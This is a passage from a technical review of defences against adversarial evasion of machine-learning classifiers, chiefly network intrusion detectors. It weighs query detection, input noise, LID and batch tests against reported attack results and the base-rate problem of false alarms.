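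They tested the boundary attack, which takes small random steps along the boundary, and NES, which estimates the boundary's direction from random samples. Both attacks always succeeded in the end, but they set off many alarms:

| Attack | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |

Both attacks triggered one detection per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries for comparison, so if the service cleared the store after each alarm, the detector caught the attacks as early as it could. Chen and colleagues also tried disguising the queries, for example by rotating or brightening each image. The disguised attacks all still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

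This makes an attack expensive only if accounts cost a lot. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers can create fake accounts cheaply. They ran six attacks against Chen and colleagues' detector and needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack.

Blacklight, a later defence, stores all users' queries together, so using more accounts doesn't help an attacker. It reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints and rejects any query that shares too many with an earlier one. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the standard versions of the six attacks never succeeded against it.

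However, an attacker learns from each refusal that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues designed attacks that use these refusals to learn how different the queries must be, and then keep them just different enough. On CIFAR-10, success rates against Blacklight rose from 0% to between 81% and 99%. They tested four defences, including one for malware on industrial devices, and at least one attack succeeded against each of them at least 99% of the time.

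Blacklight did slow attacks. NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and the adapted version needed about 1,500. But making Blacklight stricter raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures.

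### TIKI-TAKA: query detection on network traffic

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, applied query detection to network traffic as part of a framework called TIKI-TAKA. They attacked three neural networks with 50,000 malicious flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The attacker learned only whether a flow got through, and could change 22 features, mostly timings, each by up to 20%.

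The table shows averages over the three networks when they only had to separate malicious traffic from benign:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per success | Confidence in "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 357 | 75% |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 54,093 | 59% |
| Boundary attack | 30.2% | 29,793 | 59% |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9,496 | 60% |
| NES | 16.7% | 94,905 | 79% |

Pointwise adds noise until the label flips, then undoes as many changes as it can. Opt-Attack searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. HopSkipJump, Opt-Attack and the boundary attack produced flows with only about 60% benign confidence, so a near-boundary test would probably work better against them than against Pointwise or NES.

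The first of TIKI-TAKA's three defences passes a flow only if all three networks label it benign, so an attacker must cross three boundaries. This defence cut the attacks' average success rate from 27% to 11%. The second retrains the networks on adversarial examples made with full knowledge of the models.

The third is query detection. A neural network reduces each flow to three numbers, and the detector stores up to 500 of these reduced flows for each IP address. It then computes the average distance from each new flow to its 200 nearest neighbours and blocks the address if the average is too small.

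The next table averages the success rates over the five attacks and four models, counting the vote as the fourth model:

| Stage | Malicious or benign | Identifying the attack type |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| After retraining | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| Retraining and query detection | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Zhang and colleagues write that retraining lowered the success rates to 5.78% and 6.70%, but their charts show that the rates fell by those amounts.

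The query detector raised the alarm after an average of 201 to 208 queries, almost as early as it could. With the detector in place, four of the five attacks succeeded about 6% of the time, and the fifth never succeeded. Most of the remaining successes took only one query, because the classifier already labelled the unaltered flow benign.

Infiltration traffic made up 10.4% of the test flows, and about 56% of it got past the undefended networks, which gives an overall success rate of 5.8%. It therefore probably accounts for nearly all the attacks that succeeded despite query detection. If so, query detection stopped almost every attack that had to search for the boundary.

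But these attacks did nothing to hide their queries. If an attacker could send 200 queries from each address without triggering an alarm, an average HopSkipJump search would need 271 addresses and a Pointwise search only two. An attacker with a botnet could easily have that many. Zhang and colleagues didn't test attackers who use several addresses, or who space out their queries as Feng and colleagues did.

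### What is different about networks

A user is unlikely to have an innocent reason to send an image service 200 nearly identical photographs, but computers often send similar network traffic in normal operation. A device that reports its status once a minute produces 200 similar flows in three hours and 20 minutes, which could trigger the alarm if the detector stores flows for that long.

Zhang and colleagues report no false alarms on streams simulated from their training data. If those streams mixed flows from many machines, they were much more varied than the routine traffic of one device. In a full store, the 200 nearest neighbours are the closest 40% of flows, while only 10% of dissimilar pairs in the training data were closer than the threshold. A varied stream would therefore rarely trigger an alarm, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on repetitive traffic.

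An unaltered flood or password-guessing attack can also produce thousands of similar flows, so the query detector might flag it even though nobody is searching for the boundary. The alert would still be useful, but the defender couldn't treat it as evidence of tampering.

IP addresses are also a poor substitute for user accounts, because everyone in an office may share one. Blocking a shared address would cut them all off, and their ordinary traffic could hide an attacker's queries by filling up the store of past queries.

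The attacker may not get a clear answer to a query, because an intrusion detection system doesn't normally report its decisions to the sender, as an image service does when it returns a label. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can infer its decisions from whether the target replies. This works if the system blocks malicious traffic immediately, but not if it only alerts staff while the target replies as usual.

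A system that sends no refusals would also withhold the feedback that Feng and colleagues' attacks use. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it.

### Adding noise to mislead silent probing

An attacker who gets no direct answer from the system might still learn something from its response time or use of resources. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) calls this silent probing. Its defence, Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), is meant to make what the attacker learns unreliable.

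AFP first records normal values for the traffic features and for signals such as processor use and response time. If those signals suddenly change, it checks which features have drifted from normal and assumes the attacker is probing them. It then adds random noise to feature $i$ before the classifier reads it, drawn evenly from between $-\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_i$, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\delta_i$$

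Here $\delta_i$ measures how far the feature has drifted, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly AFP responds to that drift. For example, a packet size of 600 bytes might become 603. Features that haven't drifted get only the small base amount of noise.

Ennaji and colleagues tested AFP with a random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018:

| Attack | Accuracy without AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Attacks caught without AFP | Attacks caught with AFP |
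|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search for the boundary | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1% |

Accuracy rose in every test, but the share of attacks caught fell. The silent probing test had 1,314,720 flows, of which 143,849 were attacks. A classifier that labelled everything benign would be 89.06% accurate, the same as the random forest with AFP.

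The boundary test used only 100 flows. The results without AFP fit a sample of 10 attacks and 90 benign flows, where labelling every flow benign would be 90% accurate. A detection rate of 1% isn't possible with so few attacks, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The transfer result is also uncertain, because Ennaji and colleagues give 61.5% in their table but 89.1% in their discussion.

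They argue that the low detection rate under silent probing can be useful because misled attackers may become overconfident and expose themselves. This argument is unconvincing when the classifier misses 97% of attacks.

In another test, the classifier had an accuracy of 99.3% and caught 97% of attacks, but the defence triggered on only 100 of the 1.3 million flows. The random forest had performed equally well before any attack. This suggests that AFP rarely interferes with normal operation, but it doesn't show that AFP stops attacks.

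None of these results directly measure whether the noise prevents an attacker from locating the boundary. Because the noise averages to zero, an attacker might be able to average it out by repeating each probe. That would take many more queries, which could make the search easier for a query detector to find.

### When there is no search to detect

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example offline on a surrogate model may need to send only one flow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that query detection can't catch such attacks, since there is no sequence of queries to examine.

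These attacks can still work well. In Meskini and colleagues' tests on vehicle-charging data, PGD examples made on a surrogate, with changes of up to 0.21 per feature, cut the share of anomalies one boosted-tree model detected from 92% to 75%. In the TIKI-TAKA experiments, between 22% and 90% of the adversarial flows made for one neural network also fooled another, depending on the pair.

Retraining on adversarial examples helped only partly. When the networks only had to separate malicious traffic from benign, 40% to 53% of the adversarial flows made before retraining still fooled the retrained networks, and 82% fooled the vote among all three. Flows that the networks would have mislabelled even if unmodified probably inflate these figures, but an attacker needs no search to use those flows either.

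## False alarms and what to do with flagged traffic

Ordinary flows usually far outnumber adversarial ones, but published tests rarely reflect this. In Wang and colleagues' detection tests, for example, half the inputs were adversarial. If the same detectors ran on a real network, nearly all the flows they flagged could be clean.

### A thousand altered flows in a million

Against CW on NSL-KDD, MANDA had a true-positive rate of 95.93% at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, if 1,000 of a network's million flows were adversarial, MANDA would correctly flag 959 of them and wrongly flag 49,950 clean flows. Its precision, the share of flagged flows that are adversarial, would be 1.9%. DB alone, which caught 71% of adversarial flows, would have a precision of 1.4%.

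Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in general in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether anyone can trust an alarm. The table applies MANDA's rates to a million flows:

| Share of flows that are adversarial | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
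|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 479,650 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,930 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,593 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 959 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

If 1,000 in a million flows are adversarial, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. MANDA would also have to keep catching 96% of adversarial flows at that much stricter threshold, and its published results don't show whether it could. The NSL-KDD test set is barely large enough to test this. CW fooled the classifier on at most about 10,800 records, and the matching clean sample was no larger, so a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce at most about eleven false alarms.

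DB looks worst on CICIDS2017, where catching 95% of FGSM examples means flagging 83% of clean traffic. A flag would then raise the probability that a flow is adversarial only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

### Clean traffic near the boundary

A false-positive rate of 5% also depends on clean traffic still resembling the traffic the defender used to set the threshold. Some clean traffic is likely to lie near the decision boundary for reasons unrelated to tampering. If the training data contain only a few examples of an attack type, the classifier may place the boundary around it badly. A new application can also produce traffic near the boundary. For example, a backup tool that starts sending large files to an outside server may look partly like data theft.

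Some unfamiliar traffic will land away from the boundary, where the classifier is very confident, rightly or wrongly. A near-boundary test will not flag this traffic.

Traffic also drifts as people change their software and habits. Suppose a noise test flags everything within 0.82 of the boundary, and benign flows' distances from the boundary are normally distributed with mean 2.47 and standard deviation 1. The test flags about 5% of benign flows. If a software update moves them all 0.5 closer to the boundary, the test flags about 12%, which is more than 70,000 extra flags per million benign flows. The classifier's own false alarm rate rises by less than 2 percentage points, from 0.7% to 2.4%, so someone monitoring only the classifier's accuracy might not notice why the test is flagging so much more traffic.

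Retraining the classifier would help it adapt to the drift, but it would also move the boundary, so the defender would have to set the detector's threshold again.

A detector looks better if its evaluation leaves out clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, since many of them probably lie near the boundary. The NSL-KDD classifier mislabelled 9.4% of clean records. If a hypothetical detector flagged 40% of those and 2% of the rest, its false-positive rate would be 5.6% on all clean records but 2% on the correctly labelled ones alone. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed misclassified records from their clean sample.

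They started attacks only from correctly labelled records. This is reasonable for measuring an attack, but it leaves out malicious traffic that the classifier already misses, which an attacker can send unaltered.

### Faults in CICIDS2017

Some inputs may lie near the boundary because the dataset contains errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined CICIDS2017 in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) and found problems with how its creators generated the traffic, built flows, extracted features and assigned labels. To correct these problems, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original traffic.

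One fault was that CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first packet that signalled the close of the connection, so the few packets that followed became a separate flow. These leftover flows look much alike whether or not the connection was an attack, but they can have different labels. Some flows also had attack labels even though they carried no attack data.

When near-identical flows have opposite labels, training tends to push the classifier towards scoring both labels equally for those flows. That would put unaltered flows close to the boundary and raise the false-positive rate of a test that flags flows near it. The classifier might also learn to rely on quirks of the flow extractor, which could help explain why such small changes were enough to fool it.

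The public files also include the forward header length twice. Wang and colleagues used 78 features, which suggests that they kept both. If so, DB's noisy copies of a flow would each have two different values for that length.

These faults probably aren't the main reason that DB did badly on CICIDS2017, because its performance recovered when Wang and colleagues trained two-class models on the same dataset. But the faults make the exact figures hard to trust. Rerunning the tests on the corrected data would show how much they matter. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also relies on CICFlowMeter, so results on it may have similar problems.

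### Block, review or classify again

The harm from false flags depends on what happens to flagged traffic. The simplest response is to block it, but at a 5% false-positive rate this would cut off one clean flow in twenty. Many intrusion detection systems can't block traffic because they examine only a copy of it. If such a system discards flagged records, the original packets still reach their target without anyone checking whether they are malicious.

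Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* that if the system treats every flagged flow as an attack, someone can deliberately alter harmless traffic to flood it with alarms. With a near-boundary test, the sender wouldn't have to fool the classifier, because harmless flows that stop just short of the boundary would also set off the test.

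Sending flagged flows to an analyst avoids cutting anyone off, but MANDA would produce about 51,000 flags in the example. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 850 hours. The analyst could limit the review to the highest-scoring flows, which would help if the adversarial flows scored well above the clean ones flagged by mistake.

Yuan and colleagues instead pass flagged flows to a second model. In their system, DLL-IDS, a neural network classifies every flow, and a detector then examines the outputs of the network's hidden layers. The network's label stands unless the detector flags the flow, in which case a label-spreading model, similar to MANDA's manifold model, classifies it as malicious or benign. An altered but harmless flow can therefore be labeled both "adversarial" and "benign" without causing an alarm.

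The detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the points around an input spread into. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, while in a solid it takes in about eight times as many. LID estimates this growth from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean inputs:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

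With $k = 2$, the estimate is 2.9 if the first neighbour is half as far away as the second, and 19 if it is 90% as far. Yuan and colleagues used $k = 10$ and computed an estimate for each hidden layer. Altered flows generally had higher estimates than clean ones. A support vector machine trained on clean and adversarial examples flags flows based on these estimates.

The table shows the share of adversarial examples that LID caught when the attacks could change each feature by up to 10%, next to a noise test that Yuan and colleagues ran for comparison:

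| Input | NSL-KDD, LID | NSL-KDD, noise test | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, LID | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, caught | 88.1% | 65.5% | 95.0% | 82.7% |
| BIM, caught | 82.9% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepFool, caught | 95.1% | 69.8% | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| CW, caught | 78.1% | 76.9% | 98.4% | 42.3% |
| Clean, flagged | 3.1% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 11.7% |

It isn't certain which detector Yuan and colleagues ran in the noise test. Their text describes DB, but their table labels the detector "Artifact", which is Wang and colleagues' name for Feinman and colleagues' detector. If they ran DB, the test is a rare independent check of DB alone, and its false-positive rates of 12% to 18% are discouraging.

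LID's own false-positive rate is also uncertain. Another of Yuan and colleagues' tables implies that the same kind of detector flagged 11% of clean NSL-KDD records, compared with 3.1% here, and they don't explain the difference. Even at 3.1%, only about one flag in forty would be correct in the million-flow example. False flags do less harm in DLL-IDS because they only send the flow to another model for classification.

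The next table shows how often the neural network alone and the whole system correctly labelled traffic as malicious or benign, using 2,000 samples for each row:

| Input | NSL-KDD, network | NSL-KDD, DLL-IDS | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, network | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, DLL-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 91.8% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| FGSM | 75.7% | 90.2% | 32.0% | 95.0% |
| BIM | 67.3% | 86.2% | 22.5% | 88.5% |
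| DeepFool | 32.3% | 72.2% | 18.5% | 71.5% |
| CW | 17.9% | 71.7% | 17.1% | 63.7% |

DLL-IDS greatly improved accuracy on altered traffic and lost less than half a percentage point on clean traffic. It still missed a third of the malicious flows altered with CW on NSL-KDD. The second model, which uses label spreading, often limits the system's accuracy. LID detected 95% of DeepFool examples on NSL-KDD, but overall accuracy was only 72%, close to the label-spreading model's 75% on DeepFool examples.

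Label spreading alone was 94.3% accurate on clean NSL-KDD records, the same as the neural network in that test, and 77.8% accurate on CW examples, compared with 71.7% for the full system. The CW comparison is rough because the limits on the attacks may have differed, but the results raise the question of why the network should classify anything on this dataset. One reason could be speed, since label spreading has to compare each flow with many others.

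These figures are also relevant to MANDA, whose manifold test caught at least 94% of altered NSL-KDD records. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, label spreading recognised the true class of between 75% and 89% of these records, so its accuracy may not fully explain MANDA's detection rate. Label spreading still did much better than a k-nearest-neighbours model, which managed 57% against CW. It therefore seems to use more than the closest neighbours, but it is far from immune to the attacks.

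None of the attacks on DLL-IDS targeted the detector or the second model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had already defeated LID on images with a carefully designed version of CW. They argue that their network's fully connected layers make LID more reliable, but their model for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is convolutional, so the argument doesn't cover half of their results.

### Testing batches instead of single flows

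If many of the thousand adversarial flows come from one machine, a defender might notice that the machine's traffic as a whole looks unusual, even when no single flag is trustworthy. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, similarly tested whether each batch of inputs came from the same distribution as a set of clean inputs.

Their main measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity score $k$ that is high for inputs that are close together. For clean inputs $x, x'$ and batch inputs $y, y'$, it is

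$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4. If the groups come from the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling error.

Grosse and colleagues' test often gave a confident result with about 50 adversarial inputs on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. It can't identify which inputs someone altered, and they concede in a footnote that it is vulnerable to later attacks based on optimisation.

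Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average and misses other signs of tampering. Their detector combines two measures from the classifier's last hidden layer. The first compares how widely the batch and the clean set are spread. The second adds random noise to each input 200 times and compares how the hidden-layer outputs vary, so it can test whether a batch lies near the boundary. In a simulation, reducing the inputs' distance from the boundary from 0.5 to 0.02 raised the second measure from zero to 1.64 and left the first almost unchanged.

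To set the threshold, USAD pools the batch with the clean set, repeatedly splits the pool into two random groups, and computes the combined score for each split. It flags the batch if the original score is higher than 95% of the scores from the random splits. If the batch comes from the same distribution as the clean set, the original grouping is equivalent to another random split, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Zhou and colleagues prove this bound, and a defender can choose a limit other than 5%.

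The guarantee applies to each batch, so it doesn't remove the base-rate problem. A million flows make 20,000 batches of 50. If the 1,000 adversarial flows fill 20 of those batches and USAD detects them all, it could also flag up to about 1,000 clean batches, which would reduce precision to about 2%. A false-alarm limit of 0.1% would allow at most about 20 false alarms, so at least about half the flags would be correct. Such a strict limit might be practical for batches, because 50 altered inputs together give much stronger evidence than one.

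It would not help if the attacker spread the flows out. The table shows how often USAD flagged batches of images altered with PGD:

| Share of the batch that is adversarial | Batches of 50 | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

USAD did no better than chance when one image in 50 was altered. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, halving the adversarial share requires about four times as much data for the same detection rate. The clean set has to grow too. Their clean set stayed at 100 images, so making the batches twenty times larger increased the effective amount of data only 2.7 times. On a network, grouping flows by sender could keep the adversarial share high, but an attacker could lower it by sending harmless traffic from the same address.

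The guarantee also covers only clean batches that match the clean set. Zhou and colleagues tested batches that don't match it, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. At a nominal false-alarm limit of 5%, the two measures flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of its unaltered batches. When the researchers raised the thresholds until only 1% of those batches triggered an alarm, both measures still caught over 99% of PGD batches. A defender could similarly set the threshold using clean traffic from many different days, although traffic may change far more from day to day than these two sets of photographs differ.

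Network traffic also breaks the assumption that inputs are independent. One download or scan can produce dozens of related flows, so an ordinary batch from one machine may look very different from a random sample of clean traffic. USAD's tests all used images or video, and they don't show how often this would cause false alarms.

USAD had mixed results against attackers who knew about it. When attackers modified PGD to also lower the detector's score, USAD still caught 82% of batches of 10 and nearly all batches of 20 or more. When they modified CW in the same way, USAD caught only 45% of batches of 50. Testing batches did help, since a recent detector that examines single images caught none of the examples from a comparable attack. But the modified CW used $\kappa = 0$ and one fixed weight for evading the detector, so an attacker who tuned the weight or raised $\kappa$ might evade USAD more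 often.
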